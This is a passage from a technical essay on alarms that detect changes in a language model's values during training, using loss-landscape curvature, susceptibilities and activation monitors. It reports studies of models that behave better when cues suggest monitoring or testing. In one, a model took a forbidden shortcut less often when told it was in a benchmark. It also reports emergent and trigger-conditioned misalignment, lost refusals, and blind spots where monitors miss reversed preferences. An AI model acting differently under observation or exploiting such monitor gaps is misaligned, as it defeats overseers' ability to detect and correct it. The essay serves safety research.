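| 100 instructions selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Answers to harmful requests | 3.98 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

The researchers write that all fine-tuning increased harmfulness, but two of the LoRA scores for LLaMA are slightly below the starting score.

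Each trained model received an overlap score, ΔwᵀFΔw, computed from the total change in the compressed weights. When all the weights were trained, the score was clearly higher for the advice datasets and the openly harmful one than for the benign ones. It did not single out the 100 selected instructions, and it showed no clear relation to harmfulness under LoRA. A low score did not guarantee safety either. Training on the maths problems, which belong to the benign group, took Qwen to 3.42.

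All of these measurements come from finished models, and none tracks the alignment loss during training. The experiments therefore support a link between overlap and harm but don't test the fourth-power law.

### Which landscape to measure

The F in this theory comes from alignment requests and desired answers. The fine-tuning loss determines where the weights move, but the alignment loss determines whether that move does damage, so a team that measures the loss landscape only on the fine-tuning data would be measuring the wrong landscape. In the example with u and v, the fine-tuning loss has the same Hessian everywhere, so an alarm based on its curvature would detect no change while the alignment loss rose from 0 to 2.

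Detecting the change depends on the measure as well as the inputs. The alignment loss in that example, ½λv², also has constant curvature, so measuring curvature afresh at each checkpoint would miss the change even on the alignment requests, just as it missed the reversal from refusing to complying. The overlap score would rise because it uses the distance from the starting weights. Springer and colleagues likewise recommend tracking how far the weights move into the sensitive subspace during training.

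If F itself changes, a team has to update it. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes a training method that periodically re-estimates the directions important for general abilities, because the local geometry can shift during training. An alarm could also re-estimate its sensitive directions, but it should keep measuring movement from the original checkpoint. If it resets that reference at every update, small changes can again add up without crossing the threshold.

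Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, found that curvature measured on safety data can change a great deal. After fine-tuning an aligned model on 100 ordinary instructions, they measured the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher information for one weight matrix in the final layer. It rose 11.2-fold on requests that the model should refuse. In a second model, which they had trained to answer science questions, it rose only 1.2-fold on those questions. These are different models, each measured on its own data, so the comparison doesn't show how two landscapes of the same model would differ. The result is still a reason to include safety data in the measurement, and to measure layers separately, since the largest eigenvalue fell in the middle layers.

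Guo and colleagues dispute the claim that alignment sits in a sharply curved region. In their measurements, alignment training lowered the largest eigenvalues by roughly a factor of 100 in most layers, and fine-tuning then raised them again near the output. Springer and colleagues also find that a few directions dominate, but they did not compare aligned models with unaligned ones.

Part of the disagreement may come from how Guo and colleagues computed the Fisher information. They used gradients for a fixed refusal rather than for answers sampled from the model. For a weight that acts directly on the log-odds of refusing, this version gives (1 − p)², where p is the probability of refusal, which falls as refusal becomes more likely. A rise in 1 − p from 1% to 3.3% would increase it elevenfold. The measure is therefore sensitive to lost refusals, but a team could read p directly from the model's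 output with much less computation.

A sensitive subspace may not be specific to safety. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) studied five Llama and Qwen models. They took the main directions in which alignment or safety training had moved the weights, and restricted later fine-tuning updates to those directions. This preserved more of what the models had learned than restricting updates to random directions did, both for solving maths problems and for giving harmful answers. When they instead removed those directions from an update trained on a mixture of maths and harmful examples, maths ability and harmfulness fell together. They defined the directions by weight changes, not Fisher information, so this doesn't refute Springer and colleagues. But if the two kinds of direction are similar, useful learning would also trigger an alarm that monitors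 movement along them, and would do so more often under a cumulative rule.

### Whether changes of goal are abrupt

None of this would matter much if important changes always came in jumps. The theoretical case for jumps comes from singular learning theory and concerns a Bayesian learner, like the idealised one in the theory of Elliott and colleagues. Hoogland and colleagues present it through Watanabe's free energy formula. After n examples, the free energy of a region of weights with loss ℓ and LLC λ is approximately

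nℓ + λ·ln n,

and almost all of the learner's belief sits in the region with the lowest value. As in their theory, the belief moves at some critical n from a simple solution to a more complex one with a lower loss.

Even in the theory that predicts jumps, change is gradual when the two solutions differ only slightly in loss and complexity. If the complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower and an LLC 10 higher, the switch comes at about 9,100 examples, and the probability of the complex solution rises from 1% to 99% between about 8,600 and 9,630. If both differences are a hundred times smaller, the critical n is the same but there is no jump. The probability is at least 36% throughout and doesn't reach 99% until about 57,000 examples. The terms omitted from the formula matter more in this second case, so its numbers are only illustrative.

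Ordinary training follows a single path through the weights, whereas Bayesian learning maintains a probability distribution over them. Hoogland and colleagues cite small autoencoders in which both kinds of learning made rapid transitions, but they treat the connection as an analogy and expect changes in larger models to be more gradual. The founders of developmental interpretability had called the connection a conjecture in 2023. In a review of their post, Vanessa Kosoy wrote that the theory was missing an account of how Bayesian inference relates to ordinary training, and she doubted that transitions should be the main focus of study.

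A change could be gradual because it consists of many small ones. A model might learn to conceal mistakes in a thousand different situations, each through a separate small jump that raises the statistic by 0.01. If ten of these jumps happen between each checkpoint and the next, the statistic rises by 0.1 every time and by 10 over 100 checkpoints, as in the drift example. The training data also need not contain obviously harmful examples. Guo and colleagues selected the 100 ordinary instructions whose gradients conflicted least with safety, and fine-tuning on them still led aligned models to comply with more than half of a set of harmful requests.

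A change could also be gradual because the model already has the disposition and training only strengthens it. Training then doesn't have to replace one solution with another, so the free-energy argument doesn't predict a jump. If the disposition grows along directions that the data already constrain, as the bracket circuit did, a curvature count hardly changes.

A model may lose its refusals through this kind of gradual change. When Guo and colleagues decoded the intermediate layers of a fine-tuned model, they found the signal for refusing was still there but the signal for complying had become stronger. Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to zero, which suggests the model had kept most of what it needed to refuse.

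Whether such a shift looks abrupt depends partly on the training method and on which checkpoints one examines. In the same study, full fine-tuning on 100 examples, just 25 updates, raised the rate of harmful answers in one aligned Llama model from 0% to 59.6%. A team that saved a checkpoint only at the end would have seen a single jump. With LoRA, the rate was 11% after training on 100 examples and 31.2% in a separate run on 5,000.

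Even a steady internal change can produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose the log-odds of refusing a request fall evenly from +5 to −5 over 100 checkpoints, and the model always gives its more probable answer. It refuses until checkpoint 50 and complies after that, although the log-odds fall no faster at that point than at any other. This weakens Wentworth's argument that gradual change gives outsiders time to see where behaviour is heading. Outsiders who record only the answers get no warning, even though the decline is visible in the log-odds from the first few checkpoints.

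## How much the measurement data must cover

Log-odds can shift long before a model's answers change, but a team will see the shift only on requests where it records the log-odds. Landscape statistics have the same limit. A team has to choose its measurement data before it knows what kind of change to expect, so it needs a way to decide which inputs to include and how many.

### Listing the conditions

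A sensible start is to list the conditions under which a changed value could show. For a language model, these include at least:

- the topic of the request;
- the stakes, meaning how much harm a bad choice would do;
- the tools available, from none at all to running code or spending money;
- apparent oversight, meaning whether the input suggests that somebody will check the work;
- the length of the task, from a single answer to many hours of work.

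OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes tests for agents that get around restrictions, mislead users, take destructive actions or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI is extending these tests to more kinds of deployment software, realistic research work and longer interactions. The company acknowledges that no one can test a model in every possible situation.

The data must combine conditions, because a changed value may show only when two of them occur together. Researchers at TCS Research and KIIT Bhubaneswar gave ten language models everyday dilemmas and a rule that required them to set aside a value, such as sympathy. Fadelli, in *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, reports that the models followed the rule more often if the prompt suggested that someone might monitor the answers. Averaged over 32 values, the gap ranged from about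 5 to 50 percentage points, depending on the model. After allowing for noise, about a quarter of the variation in the gaps came from particular pairings of model and value. Part of this may reflect the rule's wording, which differed for each value. Still, a team that varies oversight on one topic can't assume that the result holds for another.

Combining 30 topics, 3 levels of stakes, 4 sets of tools, 3 levels of oversight and 3 task lengths gives 3,240 combinations. Software testers often settle for covering every pair of conditions, which here takes only 120 well-chosen combinations. But those 120 include only a third of the 360 ways to combine a topic, a set of tools and a level of oversight. Tests of those 120 could easily miss a model that misbehaves only on financial tasks, with access to payments and no sign of oversight.

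### How many random inputs

A random sample of real requests needs no list. Suppose a behaviour appears on a share p of deployment inputs. The chance that n random inputs include none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). To keep this below 5%, n has to be at least ln 20 / p, which is about 3/p:

| Share of inputs that show the behaviour | Sample for a 95% chance of including one | Sample for a 95% chance of including ten |
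|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1,570 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 157,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 15.7 million |

A behaviour that appears once in a million requests is not negligible in a widely used model. If users send the model 100 million requests a day, the behaviour appears about 100 times a day.

The formula also assumes that the inputs are independent. If the revealing inputs are grouped in conversations of 20, and the team samples whole conversations of that length, three million inputs amount to only 150,000 independent draws. The chance that the sample includes a one-in-a-million behaviour then falls from 95% to 14%.

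One revealing input may be enough for someone who reads every answer, but it barely changes an average over three million inputs. The covered fraction ε is then 0.00000033. With the curvature of 300 and the Pythia-6.9B settings used earlier, the direction would add 0.0000017 to the LLC estimate. Drawing more random inputs doesn't solve this, because ε approaches p as the sample grows. The sampler may also never use the revealing input. If it takes 200 steps with 1,000 different inputs each, it uses 200,000 of the three million, so it has a 1 in 15 chance of including the revealing one.

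To raise ε, the team has to choose inputs that are more likely than average to be revealing. Suppose one category makes up 0.1% of deployment and contains every revealing input. Within that category, the behaviour appears once in a thousand inputs instead of once in a million. A sample of 3,000 inputs from the category then has a 95% chance of including at least one revealing input, and ε is a thousand times larger. But if the team samples only from other categories, ε is zero.

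### One data set or many

Having chosen its categories, a team can mix them into one data set or estimate a separate landscape for each. Suppose there are 30 categories of equal size, and the changed value shows in only one of them. At the same curvature and settings as before, the direction contributes:

| Where the change shows | Contribution in mixed data | Contribution when measured separately |
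|---|---|---|
| Every input in the category | 0.125 | 0.455 |
| One input in 100 in the category | 0.0017 | 0.045 |

Mixing can also hide large changes that offset each other. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) retrained a reward model, which scores answers so that developers can train other models to earn high scores. They wanted the reward model, based on Gemma 2 9B (an open language model with about 9 billion weights), to rely less on length and formatting. Its overall accuracy on a benchmark barely changed, from 66.9% to 66.4%. But one category consisted of requests that a model should answer, where the wrong choice was a refusal. In this category, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, on comparisons where the right answer was also the longer or more heavily formatted one. These figures are accuracies, not landscape statistics,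 but averaging over categories can hide changes in either.

Measuring categories separately creates more chances for false alarms, but this is a minor drawback. If the noise is independent and normally distributed, a threshold of 3.6 standard deviations keeps the expected number of false alarms in a run of 154 checkpoints to 0.05. With 30 categories, the threshold has to rise to 4.4 to keep that number the same. In the example, separate measurement makes the signal between 3.6 and 27 times larger, which more than offsets the higher threshold if the noise in each estimate stays the same.

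### The data-refined LLC

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) define an LLC for a chosen data distribution q′, which can differ from the training distribution. They can also restrict it to a chosen set of weights V, such as one attention head, and hold the other weights fixed. Let vol(ε′) be the volume of nearby settings of V whose loss on q′ is within ε′ of the checkpoint's loss. Then

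λ(V, q′) = −lim log₂[vol(ε′/2) / vol(ε′)] as ε′ → 0.

If halving the permitted loss increase shrinks the volume to a quarter, λ is 2. The data-refined LLC uses all the weights and a chosen data distribution q′, while the weight-refined LLC uses the training distribution and a chosen set of weights V. The estimator is the usual one, except that the sampler draws its batches from q′ and perturbs only the weights in V.

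The definition requires the checkpoint to be at a local minimum of the loss on q′. Training lowers the average loss on the training data, so a checkpoint may well not be at the minimum for a given category. The researchers acknowledge that they have no clear way to check this condition, and that checkpoints during training are unlikely to meet it. They trust the order of their estimates more than the exact values.

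The researchers tested the measure on a small transformer with two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs, trained on the Pile, a large collection of mixed text. At the end of training, the two induction heads in the second layer had almost identical estimates on the Pile, but one head's estimate was clearly higher on computer code. The researchers predicted that this head had specialised in patterns common in code, and checked by disabling each head in turn. The predictions that worsened most without this head involved more punctuation and special characters than those that worsened most without the other. The estimates on the Pile did not reveal this difference, even though the Pile contains some code.

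Another experiment comes closer to what an alarm would have to detect, because it followed a change of role during training. The researchers used a one-layer transformer to generate text containing only simple word sequences, and measured the two-layer model's heads on that text. Partway through training, some first-layer heads began to lose information about simple sequences, relative to their estimates on the Pile. This suggested that they were starting to pass information to the second layer to help predict more complex sequences, such as nested brackets. Interventions on the connections between the heads supported this account and its timing. Data that isolated the old role helped show that the heads were leaving it, and a team could similarly measure a model on inputs that isolate a value the team wants to preserve. However, a head's role in predicting brackets is much easier to isolate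 than honesty, and the researchers studied only small models.

The number of estimates is the number of categories times the number of checkpoints, so 30 categories and 154 checkpoints require 4,620 estimates. At 800 gradient steps each, these take about 3.7 million steps. That is about 25 times the computation of a 150,000-step training run if the batches are the same size, or a quarter of it if the measurement batches are a hundredth the size. Using all 3,240 combinations instead of 30 categories would multiply either figure by 108. Measuring components separately multiplies the number of estimates again. The Pythia-1B study by Ji and colleagues needed 22,176 measurements for a single kind of data, so 30 categories would require 665,280.

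### Susceptibilities

Susceptibilities, the measure that picked out strings for the parentheses models, can reduce this cost, because one run of the sampler on the ordinary data provides information about many categories. Suppose a team replaces a small share h of its data with inputs from another distribution, q′. Let φ be a quantity that depends on the weights, such as the loss on a benchmark. The susceptibility χ is the rate at which the average of φ over the sampled weights changes as h rises from zero, divided by nβ. The team doesn't have to alter the data to find it, because the rate equals a covariance over the weights already sampled:

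χ = −Cov[φ(w), L′(w) − L(w)],

where L is the loss on the ordinary data and L′ is the loss on q′.

For example, a model with one weight might have the loss L = ½w² on ordinary data and L′ = 3/2 · w² on the new inputs. If φ is L, nβ = 9 and γ = 1, the sampled weights have a variance of 0.1, the average of φ is 0.05, and χ is −0.01. If 1% of the data comes from q′, the formula predicts that the average of φ will fall by 9 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0009, because the new inputs constrain the weight more tightly.

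Wang and Murfet use the fact that the susceptibility for a group of inputs is the average of the susceptibilities for its individual inputs. A team that saves the loss on each input at each sampled setting of the weights can therefore regroup the inputs later without running the sampler again, which helps if someone thinks of a new category halfway through a training run. But a susceptibility describes the response to a small shift from the ordinary data mix, and a category that makes up 0.01% of that mix may be far from it. The 2026 paper *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* computes susceptibilities around other mixtures, by analogy with the data-refined LLC, but each new mixture needs its own run of the sampler.

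Susceptibilities also can't make up for inputs that the team doesn't have. In the model a·x₁ + b·x₂, suppose again that x₂ = 0 in all the ordinary data, that φ is the ordinary loss, and that the team shifts the data towards the revealing input (0, 1). The ordinary loss depends only on a, and the loss on the revealing input depends only on b. The sampler perturbs the two weights independently, so the two losses don't vary together, and the susceptibility is the same for b = +1 and b = −1. Using the loss on the revealing input as φ could expose the change, but a team that had this input could read the model's answer to it.

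The reward-model study is the first to use susceptibilities to reshape training data beyond small models and synthetic tasks. Wang, Donoway and Murfet used the losses on easy, normal and hard comparisons as φ. In the hard comparisons, the wrong answer was longer or more heavily formatted than the right one. They computed how each of 74,508 training pairs affected these losses, used the results to weight each pair, and retrained the reward model. Accuracy on hard comparisons rose by 14.2 percentage points. The same data weights also worked on versions of Gemma 2 with about 2 billion and 27 billion parameters, and partly on Llama 3.1 8B. Measurements of local geometry can therefore contain useful information about training data in models of this size.

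Even so, the method didn't prevent the collapse on requests the model should answer. Each of the three losses was an average over all topics, so the retraining target did not treat those requests separately. The researchers later traced the collapse largely to a small class of training pairs whose rejected answer was a short refusal, and confirmed this by changing how they treated those pairs. They found the cause because a benchmark had a category for the affected requests. When they used 15 losses, one for each combination of category and difficulty, overall accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 4.3 points.

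### Reversed preferences on fully covered data

Full coverage still doesn't guarantee that a landscape statistic will detect a change, as the switch from refusing to complying showed. The same blind spot affects any model that chooses between two options and picks the first with probability

p = σ(b·x), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)),

and x describes how the options differ. The Fisher information for b is x²p(1 − p). Replacing b with −b turns p into 1 − p, so the Fisher information stays the same for every x, and therefore for every possible data set. With x = 1:

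| | b = 2 | b = 0 | b = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the first option | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Fisher information | 0.105 | 0.250 | 0.105 |
| Loss if the label is the first option | 0.127 | 0.693 | 2.127 |
| KL divergence from the checkpoint with b = 2 | 0 | 0.328 | 1.523 |

When the loss is measured against the checkpoint's own predictions, the landscape around b = −2 is a mirror image of the one around b = 2, so no measure of volume or curvature can distinguish the two at any resolution. Only a checkpoint saved while b passes near zero would show a difference.

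Reward models have this symmetry too, because they usually model a preference between two answers as the sigmoid of the difference in their scores. If the final layer is a plain weighted sum, changing the sign of all its weights reverses every preference. The trace and all the eigenvalues of the Fisher information stay the same, so they can't be used to distinguish the original reward model from one that has come to prefer the worse answer in every comparison.

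Labels or a fixed earlier checkpoint reveal the reversal through the value of the loss, not its curvature. But labels help only if they favour one option. If the recorded choices are split evenly, the average loss is 1.127 at both b = 2 and b = −2. Comparison with an earlier checkpoint doesn't have this weakness and takes far less computation than an LLC estimate, so it makes sense to record the divergence from that checkpoint for every category.

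### Conditions that nobody listed

A list of conditions includes only those someone thought of. A random sample can include the rest, but the covered fraction ε may be far too small. One compromise is to sort a large random sample into the listed categories and measure the leftover inputs as a separate category. If 5% of deployment inputs fit no listed category and these include all the revealing inputs, measuring them separately makes ε 20 times larger.

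The model's responses might also suggest categories. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports 510 interpretable clusters, found by grouping tokens and their contexts by their susceptibilities in Pythia-14M, a language model with about 14 million weights. The clusters ranged from general features of language to quirks of the dataset, and about half matched features found with a different interpretability method. A team could look through such clusters for kinds of input that its list had missed. But the clusters describe patterns in the text, so two requests might fall in the same cluster even though only one reveals a changed value.

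No method of sorting helps with inputs that don't exist yet. If developers give a deployed model a new tool, neither old traffic nor a list written before the change will cover the inputs that involve the tool.

### When models can distinguish tests from deployment

Test inputs can cover every topic and tool and still include no situation that the model takes to be real. If a new disposition appears only in such situations, and the model recognises all the measurement data as tests, ε is zero. Evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise a test, can therefore also cause a gap in coverage.

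Current models can often tell evaluation transcripts from deployment transcripts. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on this task. Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random evaluation transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model scored highest in each of the three closed model families tested. The researchers asked for a classification directly, so these scores don't measure how often models consider the question unprompted.

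The models also represent this distinction internally. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a linear classifier could separate evaluation from deployment using the internal activity of every model tested. It worked even before the models had learned to follow instructions, and it became more accurate afterwards. A new disposition could therefore use a signal that already exists. Connecting that signal to the choice of answer might take only a small change in the weights, like changing b from zero, and leave little trace on inputs that the model classifies as tests.

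Evidence that models act on the distinction is more mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to an artificial coding task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With the line added, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 7% of attempts, down from 34%. The earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it tentative. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's own figures for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of audit transcripts, internal measurements linked a concrete choice to the model treating the situation as a test, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the behaviour better or worse.

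Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. Stating that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but describing the evaluation's purpose did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results in opposite directions. Some earlier work found little effect of any kind. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models differed in compliance by more than 1%.

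A team can check how often its model mentions being in a test, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) warns that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. A better approach is to include real deployment transcripts in the measurement data as a separate category, matched by topic to the test inputs. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that models judged transcripts partly by the style of the model that had written them, and that having another model rewrite up to the last nine messages did not remove the effect. They recommend using transcripts from the same model family, which a developer would normally have from its previous release.

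### Relying on shared circuitry

A team that can't obtain the inputs that reveal a change must rely on the change also affecting the loss landscape on other inputs. The new disposition must then depend on weights that matter for the measured answers, and the change must alter the shape of the measured landscape more than ordinary learning does.

There is some evidence for shared weights. In the cheese experiment, the change of goal often left traces on grids where both goals required the same behaviour. The two induction heads were active on both code and general text. The clusters found in Pythia-14M also remained coherent when researchers used susceptibilities from models with up to 1.4 billion weights, so the patterns aren't specific to one tiny model. None of this evidence concerns a disposition to deceive or conceal.

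It isn't enough for the measurement data to use the same weights as the value, as the reversed preference shows. The induction heads also contributed jointly to predictions on general text, and their estimates on that text were almost equal even though the heads had different specialities.

The assumption that the effect would stand out from ordinary learning has the least support. The corner-only measurements were very noisy, and most of the change in Pythia-1B's Fisher trace was a trend shared across the whole model. None of these experiments measured how much a change in a language model's values shifts a landscape statistic on inputs where the model's behaviour stays the same. Until somebody measures this, a team should treat a category as covered only if the team has measured inputs from that category.

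## Testing the alarm with planted changes

A team can estimate how often its alarm misses a change in values by deliberately training test models to acquire a known disposition. It runs the alarm on their checkpoints as it would in a real run and counts how often the alarm fails to fire. This miss rate applies only to changes like the planted ones, so the choice of which changes to plant matters as much as the number of tests.

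### What to plant

The most convenient change to plant is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model misbehave broadly on unrelated prompts. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained GPT-4o only on insecure code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Other researchers have since produced the effect in many model families, with training data such as bad medical advice and risky financial advice.

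Ordinary emergent misalignment is an easy test for an alarm because the misbehaviour appears on many kinds of prompt. Misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is a harder test. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three common remedies: mixing good examples into the bad data, fine-tuning on good examples afterwards, and adding training prompts that give the bad behaviour an innocent explanation. All three can produce models that look aligned in standard evaluations but misbehave when the prompt contains a cue from the bad training data. Qureshi describes one such model, trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal recipes. It generally behaved well but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even if it had nothing to do with cooking.

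A model like this makes a good test because the team knows the trigger and can decide how often it occurs in the measurement data. The team should vary three things:

| What to vary | How to vary it |
|---|---|
| Covered fraction | Measure the same checkpoints on data sets with the trigger in 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 100% of the inputs |
| Separate or shared parts of the network | Train only newly added weights that stay inactive without the trigger, or train the existing weights |
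| Pace | Put all the planted examples in one short stretch of training, or spread the same number over the whole run |

The team can vary the covered fraction by taking more measurements, without any more training, so this design needs only four kinds of run. The team should report the covered fraction as the share of token positions that reveal the change, rather than the share of texts.

The team also has to check that each change took the intended form. If the change sits in separate weights, deleting them should remove the new behaviour and leave all other answers unchanged. If the change is meant to be slow, the log-odds of the new behaviour should move steadily, even if the answers flip at one checkpoint.

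One useful test, which needs no training, is to flip the signs in a reward model's final layer. An alarm based only on the Fisher information has to miss this reversal. If the alarm fires anyway, the code has a mistake or the estimate is very noisy.

### A benign run for each planted change

An alarm that fires during every fine-tuning run would catch every planted change, so each planted run needs a benign control run of equal length. Domingues and colleagues trained control models for 12 of the 13 harmful datasets in their benchmark. They trained each control on the same prompts with aligned answers, using the same settings and random seed, so any difference between the two models comes from the answers.

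The answers should also match in length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. A landscape alarm could likewise react to a change in answer length that happens to accompany the change in values, rather than to the change in values itself.

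The partner should also learn about as much as the planted model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment usually increased as the loss on the harmful training data fell. They tried several learning-rate schedules on one dataset, but none gave a clearly better-aligned model at a similar or lower loss. An alarm that only tracks how much a model has learned could therefore appear to detect misalignment. If the benign partner's loss falls by a similar amount, such an alarm will fire on both runs, and its firing on the partner will count as a false alarm.

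### Fixing the labels and the threshold

Training on harmful data doesn't always change a model's behaviour, so the team has to label each run by what the model does. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* reports training four main models on a dataset of number sequences that its creators had designed to cause emergent misalignment. None of the models crossed the danger line, so these runs counted as benign.

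The labels are noisy near that line. If a model's true misalignment rate is 6% and a judge grades 72 answers, the measured rate has a standard error of about 2.8 percentage points. Some apparent misses will therefore be labelling errors, and some real misses will go uncounted. A team can reduce these errors by grading several hundred answers per checkpoint, or by planting changes large enough to push the misalignment rate well past the line.

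A single rate also doesn't show which kinds of misbehaviour occurred. Domingues and colleagues scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, sycophancy and dangerous content, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. An alarm might miss every model that deceives even if it catches every model that gives dangerous advice, so the team should count misses for each behaviour.

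The team should set the alarm's threshold on separate calibration runs and keep it fixed during the test, because choosing it afterwards can make an alarm look much better than it is. When the trait-space researchers applied their monitor to models trained with a different method, it missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints at the original threshold. The best threshold they could find cut this to 8.9%, but they chose it knowing which checkpoints were dangerous, and nobody knows that during a real run.

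The team counts results by run. Neighbouring checkpoints have almost the same weights, so ten checkpoints from one run provide much less evidence than ten runs. For each planted run, the team records whether the alarm fired by the time the behaviour changed, fired later, or never fired. For each benign run, it records whether the alarm fired at all.

### A monitor that researchers have tested this way

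The trait-space monitor is the best available example of such a test, although it reads a model's internal activity (its activations) and not its loss geometry. It tracks seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. The researchers built and used it in four steps:

1. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it, and combined each prompt with 30 questions. The difference between the average activations in the two cases gives a direction for the trait. They found these directions once, before fine-tuning.
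2. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far its average activation had moved along each direction since the start. This gives seven numbers per checkpoint.
3. They trained a random forest, a standard statistical model, to predict the misalignment rate from the seven numbers. The calibration data came from 48 runs on four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture with some harmful requests, and ordinary maths problems.
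4. The monitor flagged a checkpoint if the predicted rate was above 6%, the same line that defined a dangerous checkpoint.

The test used three other datasets, four models with 7 to 9 billion weights each, and three random seeds, for a total of 36 runs. The runs produced 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe checkpoints (2.0%).

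The monitor gave little advance warning. Of the 24 runs that became dangerous, it flagged four before they did, 16 at the same checkpoint and four afterwards. All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so one could also call them early warnings.

The researchers gave several simpler signals the same task. Some of these are closer to what a landscape alarm would use:

| Signal | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
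|---|---|---|---|
| Seven traits | 4 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Size of the weight update in each layer | 37 | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Size of the average shift in activations | 52 | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 102 | 47.0% | 15.9% |
| Size of the weight update, as one number | 109 | 50.2% | 16.7% |

The loss and the total weight update each missed about half of the dangerous checkpoints and raised about eight times as many false alarms as the seven traits did. Splitting the weight update by layer helped a lot, which supports measuring parts of a network separately. But neither the loss nor the size of the weight update measures the shape of the loss landscape, so an LLC alarm might do better or worse than both.

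The choice of directions mattered more than their number. Seven random directions missed 43.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9%. The seven traits worked well partly because the researchers knew roughly what kind of change to look for.

### Where the monitor's miss rate stops applying

The 1.8% figure depends heavily on the conditions of the test:

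| Change in conditions | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Original test | 1.8% |
| Another model rewrote the prompts that define the traits | 8.8% |
| Full fine-tuning instead of small added matrices | 21.7% |
| No harmful advice or reckless sports stories in the calibration data | 68.0% |
| A 14-billion-weight Qwen model, with calibration only on other models | 100% |
| Models that were already misaligned at the start | 100% |

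Recalibrating on the larger Qwen model's own runs lowered its miss rate to 16.4%. For models that started out misaligned, recalibration mostly replaced misses with false alarms. The 68.0% result may be the most relevant to a landscape alarm. With those datasets removed, three of the four models had almost no dangerous examples left in their calibration data, and the monitor missed every dangerous checkpoint in those three. It missed only 1.9% in the fourth, which still had plenty of dangerous examples.

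The test also favoured the monitor because many of its 115 prompts are open-ended questions about everyday subjects, the kind on which emergent misalignment shows. The researchers explicitly say that their evaluation does not support conclusions about deliberately hidden backdoors or behaviour that depends on whether a model recognises a test. A model that misbehaves only when somebody mentions the sea, for example, might pass all 115 prompts with its activations almost unchanged, so the 1.8% cannot be assumed to hold for it.

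### No published miss rate for a landscape alarm

As of October 2026, no published study appears to report how often an LLC or curvature alarm misses changes in a model's values. Research on the LLC has mostly dealt with skills and internal structure. For example, *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) examines small models that grok, meaning they suddenly start to generalise long after memorising their training data. The cheese experiment involved a change of goal, but Elliott and colleagues did not set an alarm threshold or count misses.

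The study by Rao and colleagues comes closest, since it compared misbehaviour with both the size of the gradient and how sharply the path of the added weights turned. They measured the turn at each checkpoint by comparing the weights' movement before and after it. Earlier researchers had reported a sudden turn at about the time a model became misaligned. Rao and colleagues saw a turn near step 200 of the first phase, but it did not coincide with the rise in misbehaviour and did not recur in the later phases. The path wavered throughout training, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

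This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that a change in values will be obvious in weight space. But the researchers tested only one model, mostly on one dataset, and did not measure curvature or calculate a miss rate. The miss rate of a landscape alarm is still unknown, and it could be close to 100% for some kinds of change.

### How many planted changes are enough

Suppose an alarm really misses a share m of changes. The chance that it catches all of n independent planted changes is (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 5% and n = 59, this is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.9%. If the alarm does catch all 59, a team can therefore be 95% confident that the miss rate is below 5%. Each miss raises the number of tests required:

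| Misses in the test | Tests needed to put the miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 59 |
| 1 | 93 |
| 2 | 124 |

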